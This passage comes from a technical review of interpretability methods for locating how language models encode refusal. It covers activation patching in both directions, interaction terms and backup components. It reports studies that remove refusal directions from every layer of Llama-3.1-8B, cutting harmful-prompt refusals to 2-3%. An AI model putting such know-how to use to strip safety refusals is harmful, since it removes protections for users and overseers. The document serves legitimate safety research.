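The most direct remedy is to include harmless prompts that look harmful. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) combined harmful prompts from four safety datasets, harmless prompts from Alpaca, and "pseudo-harmful" prompts from OR-Bench, a test set for over-refusal. They sorted the prompts into three classes by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse them, and trained a small network to compress the model's final activations into two numbers that predict the class.

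Many pairs of numbers would predict the class equally well, since any rotation or stretching of a good pair contains the same information. Goyal and colleagues choose among them by assuming that, for each underlying concept, some prompt would move from one particular class to another if only that concept changed. Given this assumption and a particular form for the link between concepts and behaviour, they prove that the method recovers the concepts up to their order and scale.

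Goyal and colleagues could check this on short biographies with simulated answers, where they knew that gender and occupation determined the outcome. On a scale where 1 means that each learned dimension reflects only one concept, the method scored 0.86 with Llama, compared with 0.05 for the same kind of network without the constraint. On refusals, the harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts differed along one of the two learned dimensions, and the pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts differed along the other. They interpret the first dimension as harmfulness and the second as topic.

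Nobody knows the true concepts behind refusals, so they could not check this interpretation in the same way. They acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify. They plotted the two dimensions without changing either one inside the model, so the refusal results are associations. The three sets of prompts also come from different sources, so the second dimension might reflect the style of OR-Bench instead of its topics.

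Their design covers three of the four combinations of harmfulness and wording, leaving out harmful prompts that look harmless. In the running example, three combinations would be enough. Comparing harmful with harmless donors that are both alarming gives the effect of harmfulness, 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, and comparing alarming with plain donors that are both harmless gives the effect of wording, 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. But this works only because the two effects are additive. If the component's harmfulness part mattered only when the wording was also alarming, the same three combinations could give the same figures, and only harmful, plain donors would reveal the difference.

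The forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* uses all four combinations, but varies grammatical form instead of alarming wording. Each of its 20 groups contains four prompts, which combine harmful or neutral content with the form of an instruction ("Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb") or a statement ("Bombs are explosive devices…"). The post measures how far each prompt's activations point along a direction derived from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course". In nine models, grammatical form explained far more of the variation than content did. The average partial eta squared, which is the share of variance a factor explains after setting aside the other factors' contributions, was 0.638 for form and 0.083 for content.

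The post's results don't fully support its title. Arditi and colleagues derived their direction from harmful and harmless prompts, while the post used pairs of phrases and so tested a different direction. The post also measured only activations, and a statement about bombs is not a request that a model could refuse.

The post then derived a second direction from harmful and neutral instructions alone, and grammatical form still dominated (0.613 against 0.006). This is less surprising than it seems. If activations are harm × u + form × w, a prompt's position along u is

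harm × (u·u) + form × (w·u),

which varies with form whenever u and w are not at right angles. Matching the prompts ensures that *adding* the direction adds only harmfulness. It does not ensure that *reading* the direction detects only harmfulness. The post also used principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average before it looks for the direction of greatest variation. The average difference between the harmful and neutral prompts is what a harmfulness direction ought to keep.

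Crossed prompts like these would be more useful donors. A researcher could patch a component's activations from each of the four combinations into the same set of ordinary requests and compare how often the model refuses.

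## Measuring how a component's effect depends on the rest of the model

With well-chosen donors, a researcher knows how the inserted activations differ. But the effect of inserting them also depends on the recipient, because later layers combine the component's output with whatever the bypass carries. Even an experiment without confounding can therefore measure an effect that depends partly on the rest of the model. The running example avoided this problem because its component raised the probability of refusal by 0.1 on every prompt.

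### Patching in both directions

Take a harmful prompt x that the model refuses and a harmless prompt x′ that it answers. *Noising* puts the component's activation from the harmless prompt into the harmful run. *Denoising* puts its activation from the harmful prompt into the harmless run. With Y(x, A(x′)) again standing for the outcome on x with the activation from x′, the two effects are

noising effect = Y(x) − Y(x, A(x′))

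denoising effect = Y(x′, A(x)) − Y(x′).

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore that behaviour. They warn that neither result implies the other.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the *natural indirect effect* (NIE) and the denoising effect the *pure indirect effect* (PIE). The difference between them is the *interaction*:

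INT = Y(x) − Y(x′, A(x)) − Y(x, A(x′)) + Y(x′),

so NIE = PIE + INT. (They write a and a′ for the prompts and M for the component.) Terminology varies between papers. Pearl's original natural indirect effect is the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure, so it is safer to compare formulas than names.

Suppose a model has two components, A and C, which are both on for harmful prompts and off for harmless ones. It refuses if at least one of them is on. Switching A off in the harmful run changes nothing, because C is still on, so the noising effect is 0. Switching A on in the harmless run causes a refusal, so the denoising effect is 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the model refuses only when both components are on, the results are reversed:

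| Network | Harmful | Harmful, A replaced | Harmless, A replaced | Harmless | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or C is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both A and C are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running example | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A researcher who used only noising would conclude that A plays no part in the first network, and one who used only denoising would conclude the same about the second.

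Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows only through the component. This is true in that the bypass stays at its harmless value throughout, but that value is also a particular context. If we relabel the prompts so that x is the harmless one, the NIE and PIE swap and change sign, while the interaction stays the same. Neither effect is therefore more the component's "own" than the other.

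### What an interaction can mean

A negative interaction can occur without a backup. An earlier variant of the running example had no backup, but it had an extra unit that added 0.1 to the probability of a refusal when the component was on and the wording was plain, a combination that never occurs naturally. For a harmful, alarming prompt and a harmless, plain one, the NIE in that network is still 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, but the PIE is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the interaction is −0.1.

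The size of an interaction also depends on the score. Suppose that G, the log ratio of refusing to complying first tokens, is −4 on a harmless prompt. The component adds 2 to G when its inputs come from a harmful prompt, and the bypass adds 4. These effects add, so there is no interaction in G. If the answer always starts with one of the tokens that G counts, the probability of refusal is 0.02 on the harmless prompt, 0.12 when only the component gets harmful-prompt inputs, 0.50 when only the bypass does, and 0.88 when both do. The NIE is 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 and the PIE is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, so the interaction in refusal probability is 0.28.

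Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for this reason. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. But a patch that merely damages the model tends to bring logit differences closer to zero. Suppose G is 5 on the harmful prompt and −5 on the harmless one, and a patch scrambles both runs so that G becomes 0. The noising and denoising effects are then both 5, and the interaction is 0. The component would look important and independent of its context, and the damage would be visible only in the garbled replies.

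### The recanting witness

Work on causal inference had already shown why effects along a single path are hard to isolate. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) discusses the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and it also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. Pneumonia must then affect survival directly as if the patient had taken AZT, but affect the prescription as if the patient had not. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, by analogy with a witness who changes their story.

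The difficulty remains even if researchers can run every possible experiment. A counterexample from the paper, restated here in terms of pneumonia, has three equally common types of patient:

| Patient type | World 1: with AZT | World 1: without AZT | World 2: with AZT | World 2: without AZT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| 2 | Pneumonia | Healthy | Pneumonia | Healthy |
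| 3 | Pneumonia | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |

In both worlds, two thirds of patients get pneumonia with AZT and one third get it without. A trial cannot distinguish these worlds because it observes each patient either with AZT or without it, never both. In World 1, nobody who gets pneumonia with AZT would have had it without the drug, so none of them would receive antibiotics in the imagined comparison. In World 2, half of them would have had pneumonia anyway and would receive antibiotics. Survival rates in the imagined comparison could therefore differ between the two worlds.

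Avin and colleagues prove that a recanting witness always prevents a path-specific effect from being identified from experiments alone. They also prove that, in graphs without hidden common causes, the effect can be identified if there is no recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the result as an "if and only if" condition. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes effects with a recanting witness as generally not identifiable without stronger assumptions.

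The residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component in a transformer. The stream just before an attention head feeds both the head and, by bypassing it, later layers. Isolating the path through the head would require the stream to carry its value from a harmful prompt into the head and, at the same time, its value from a harmless prompt around it.

A researcher can save the head's activation from the harmful run and insert it into the harmless run, which gives Y(x′, A(x)). This is impossible with a patient, whose type is unknown and who can't be treated both ways, but a model's weights are known and it can process both prompts from the same starting state. The other three outcomes are just as easy to obtain, so all four can be identified in a network. However, the path through the head can have one effect when the paths around the head carry harmless information and another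 when they carry harmful information, so no single number describes it.

### What makes the interaction large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that NIE = PIE + INT by writing the outcome as Φ(r, h), where r is the bypass's contribution to the residual stream and h is the component's. Each can come from either prompt, which gives the four runs, and substituting these into the definitions gives the equation. The same substitution shows that the total effect of changing the prompt is PIE + PDE + INT, where PDE, the *pure direct effect*, is Y(x, A(x′)) − Y(x′). In the network where either component is enough, the total effect is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

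Their next result concerns the size of the interaction. Let δ_A be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in the bypass. The four runs put the residual stream at the corners of a parallelogram with these sides. By integrating over the parallelogram, Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtain

INT = δ_Aᵀ H δ_B,

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the score. These derivatives measure curvature, which here means how much the effect of a small change in the component varies as the bypass changes. It follows that

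|INT| ≤ ‖δ_A‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature in the parallelogram).

For example, suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 0, and the score is its square. If the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2, the score is 0 with neither addition, 1 with only the component's, 4 with only the bypass's and 9 with both. The interaction is therefore 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The second derivative of the square is 2, and multiplying it by the two additions also gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

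The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass has the same output on both prompts, or if their effects on the score add. Avin and colleagues similarly note that path-specific effects can be identifiable in linear models despite a recanting witness. The curvature formula needs a smooth score such as G, so it doesn't apply to a judge's yes-or-no label. The definition of INT works with either.

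When a researcher replaces several components at once, they can also interact with one another. For two components in the harmful run,

joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(C) + xINT(A, C),

where xINT is their *cross-interaction*. If either component is enough for a refusal, replacing both has an effect of 1 and replacing either alone has none, so xINT is 1. If both are needed, the equation is 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. Redundancy therefore produces a negative INT for each component but a positive xINT between them.

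For larger groups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a term for every subset of two or more components (1,013 subsets for ten components) and prove by inclusion-exclusion that the terms sum to the joint effect. Single-component scores therefore can't, in general, predict the result of replacing a group.

### Measured interactions in language models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the noising and denoising effects of every attention head in several models and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

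| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| Naming who received an object | Two names swap | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun changes | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Naming who received an object | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| Naming who received an object | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
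| Completing a year later than a given one | The given year becomes one ending in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The correlation is generally lower for prompts that differ more, as the bound on the interaction would suggest. However, changing one pronoun gave a lower correlation than swapping two names.

The naming task is the one Makelov and colleagues used, in which GPT-2 Small must name Mary, not John, as the person who received the milk. Its score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 1,000 pairs in which the second prompt had new names and repeated none of them, noising and denoising gave very different pictures of some heads:

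| Head | Role | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name to the answer | +0.294 | +2.575 | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name to the answer | −0.473 | +1.085 | −1.558 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +1.082 | +0.020 | +1.062 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | +1.214 | −0.021 | +1.236 |

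The first of these, usually written L9H9, has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest noising effect. Head 6 in layer 8 has the largest noising effect but ranks 133rd for denoising. It depends on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The recipient prompt in the denoising experiment has no repeated name, so the head has no such name to steer the model away from.

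The averages also hide a lot of variation. For 22 of the 26 heads that earlier research assigned to the circuit for this task, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its mean. An average interaction near zero could likewise come from large positive and negative interactions that cancel out.

The most surprising result was that replacing all 144 heads lowered the score by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the circuit's 26 heads. Replacing the other 118 alone lowered it by 1.44, so the cross-interaction between the circuit and the remaining heads was −2.52. The remaining heads help the model name the right person when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit has been replaced. A common test of a proposed circuit is to replace everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. This test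 leaves the circuit intact, so it would detect the remaining heads' help but miss their push towards the wrong name.

### From these tasks to refusals

None of these tasks involves refusals. The model has to produce a name, a verb form, a pronoun or a year, and the score compares a few possible next tokens. The algebra applies to any component and score, but the claim that interactions are large for harmful and harmless prompts is an inference.

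There is good reason to expect an interaction in G, because the harmful and harmless prompt sets common in refusal research differ in so many ways that both δ_A and δ_B should be large. But the third factor, curvature, is unknown for refusals. If later layers mostly add up evidence of harm, the interaction could be small even for very different prompts.

Existing refusal studies have often patched in only one direction, which is not enough to calculate an interaction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* put harmless activations into harmful runs (noising), while Hu and colleagues put harmful activations into harmless runs (denoising). *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports "uniform, redundant encoding" in two Gemma models, but its noising results suggest otherwise, because the separate effects add up to far more than the total effect. We would expect this if the components work only in combination, or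 if they form a chain in which each passes on the previous one's signal. Denoising the same components is the most useful missing test, because it would help distinguish these explanations from redundancy.

### Close pairs can hide a component

The interaction is smaller when prompts are similar, so a researcher might use only minimal pairs, which also remove many differences between donors. But a component can then show an effect only if the two prompts differ in something it responds to.

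Suppose a model refuses only when a request is harmful and also contains an alarming word. Component A detects the word, and the bypass carries the harmfulness. "How do I kill a witness?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" both turn A on, so swapping its activation between them changes nothing. The NIE, PIE and interaction are all zero, even though switching A off would stop the refusal. If the harmless prompt is instead "How do I bake bread?", the NIE is 1, the PIE is 0 and the interaction is 1. This pair reveals A's effect on refusal, which occurs only when the bypass carries harmfulness.

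Vaidyanathan and colleagues observed the same trade-off in GPT-2 Small, which has four heads of a type that helps detect repetition. When the two prompts differed only by swapped names, both contained a repeated name, and noising ranked none of these heads in the top 26. With new names and no repetition, it ranked one of them second. They therefore treat interaction as information about the model, not as an error to remove. Researchers studying refusal could use both kinds of prompt pair, and should be suspicious of any component that appears with only one.

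### Redundant causes and dormant backups

Philosophers have long discussed effects with more than one sufficient cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock would have broken the bottle on its own, which makes this a case of *overdetermination*. The bottle would still have broken if either throw were removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time would detect neither. If Suzy's rock arrives first, so that Billy's never hits the bottle, the case is one of *preemption*.

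Mueller argued that interpretability research was prone to miss both kinds of redundant cause, preemption and overdetermination. At the time, researchers had found preemption in language models, where some attention heads take over when others stop working, but had not yet shown overdetermination in large models. Mueller recommended activating components that are normally off, which corresponds to denoising, as well as silencing those that are on, which corresponds to noising.

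Swapping activations in both directions reveals overdetermination but can still miss preemption. Suppose component A turns on when the prompt is harmful, component C turns on only if the prompt is harmful and A is off, and the model refuses if either is on. Without intervention, C is always off, so swapping its activation between harmful and harmless runs never changes the answer. But if the researcher replaces A's activation in the harmful run with its value from the harmless run, C turns on and the model still refuses. The refusal stops only when the researcher also holds C at its value from the harmless run.

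Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove the general point that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score that tests one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure how much each component's effect grows after they remove a known set of components. This takes two extra runs per candidate on each prompt, far fewer than testing every combination.

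In GPT-2 Small, removing the three main heads that copy the right name changed the score, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Gong and colleagues' method ranked a backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depended on which heads they removed.

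This is strong evidence that conditional tests find something that single-component tests miss, but the comparison favours conditional tests because the original researchers had also identified the backups by disabling the main heads and looking for other heads whose effects changed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these backups had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. Vaidyanathan's team replaced activations with those from another prompt, while Gong and colleagues set them to zero, so whether a head counts as a backup may depend on the replacement value.

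Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on at all. They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. They gradually moved the activation of one or two important neurons from its value on a true statement towards its value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much each of 81 other directions supported the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly as the neurons' signal weakened. Most of these 68 were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, whose contributions move in the opposite direction to the signal. In the main examples, counterweights work against the right answer in ordinary runs. Weakening the signal reduces this opposition, which can look like a repair.

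Lines fitted to results at three strengths of intervention also predicted results at two intermediate strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The evidence comes from a single task and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so it may not apply to refusals. But the design would be easy to apply to them. A researcher could insert values between the harmless and harmful activations to see whether another component responds gradually or only past a threshold, which a single replacement cannot show.

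A 2026 forum post reported that refusal is redundantly spread over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The author used 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts to find a refusal-related direction in each of the 32 layers. Removing these directions from every layer reduced refusals to 3% on 100 further harmful prompts. Removing them from every layer except layer 12, where a single-layer intervention had the largest effect, reduced refusals to 2%. The author concluded that no single layer is necessary.

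The design does not really test redundancy. If each layer could sustain refusals alone, leaving layer 12 intact should have preserved them. But the residual stream carries layer 12's output straight into layer 13, where the next intervention could remove much of the same signal, so little of layer 12's contribution may have survived. The study covered only one model and scored replies by phrase matching. The author found that the few remaining refusals in the all-layers condition were false matches, such as "cannot be overstated". A better test would replace one layer's contribution at a time, then several together, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.

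Failing to find a backup is also hard to interpret. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for distinguishing living from non-living things, then searched the rest of the network again and found almost nothing in any of four models. The paper notes that a backup might still exist if it were spread over many connections, or if it appeared only with other prompts or a different search objective.

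### What to run and report

For each pair of prompts, a refusal study needs the two ordinary runs, which are the same for all components, and one patched run in each direction for every component. Using both directions doubles the number of patched runs. If that takes too much compute, the researcher can shortlist components, but should use both directions to choose them, because a shortlist based on noising alone would leave out every component that has a sufficient backup.

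The pattern of results determines what to do next:

| NIE | PIE | Possible explanations | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Large | Another component is also sufficient, or the patch activates a route that is normally silent | Replace likely backups together with the component, and check for units that ordinary prompts leave inactive |
| Large | Near zero | The component needs something that only the harmful prompt supplies | Put several components' harmful activations into the harmless run together |
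| Large | Similar | The component adds its effect regardless of context, or the patch damages the model | Read the full replies |
| Near zero | Near zero | The component is irrelevant, is a dormant backup, or has the same activation on both prompts | Replace known components first, then test it again, and try less similar prompts |

When replacing several components together, the researcher should report the joint effect beside the sum of the separate effects. Testing all 45 pairs from a shortlist of ten components takes 11,520 more runs on 256 prompts in one direction. Testing pairs will not reveal a backup that appears only after three components are replaced, so the researcher should also replace the whole shortlist at once.

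A study should report the NIE, PIE and interaction in the same units, with their spread across prompts as well as their averages. The interaction combines four outcomes, so it is noisier than either effect. With one sampled reply per run and 256 pairs, random sampling alone can give it a standard error of up to 0.06. Using G avoids this noise, but an interaction in G may not correspond to one in refusal rates, so a study that makes claims about refusals should report the interaction in both. It should also report how similar the paired prompts were, because a small interaction measured on near-identical prompts is no evidence that the component works independently of the rest of the model on other prompts.
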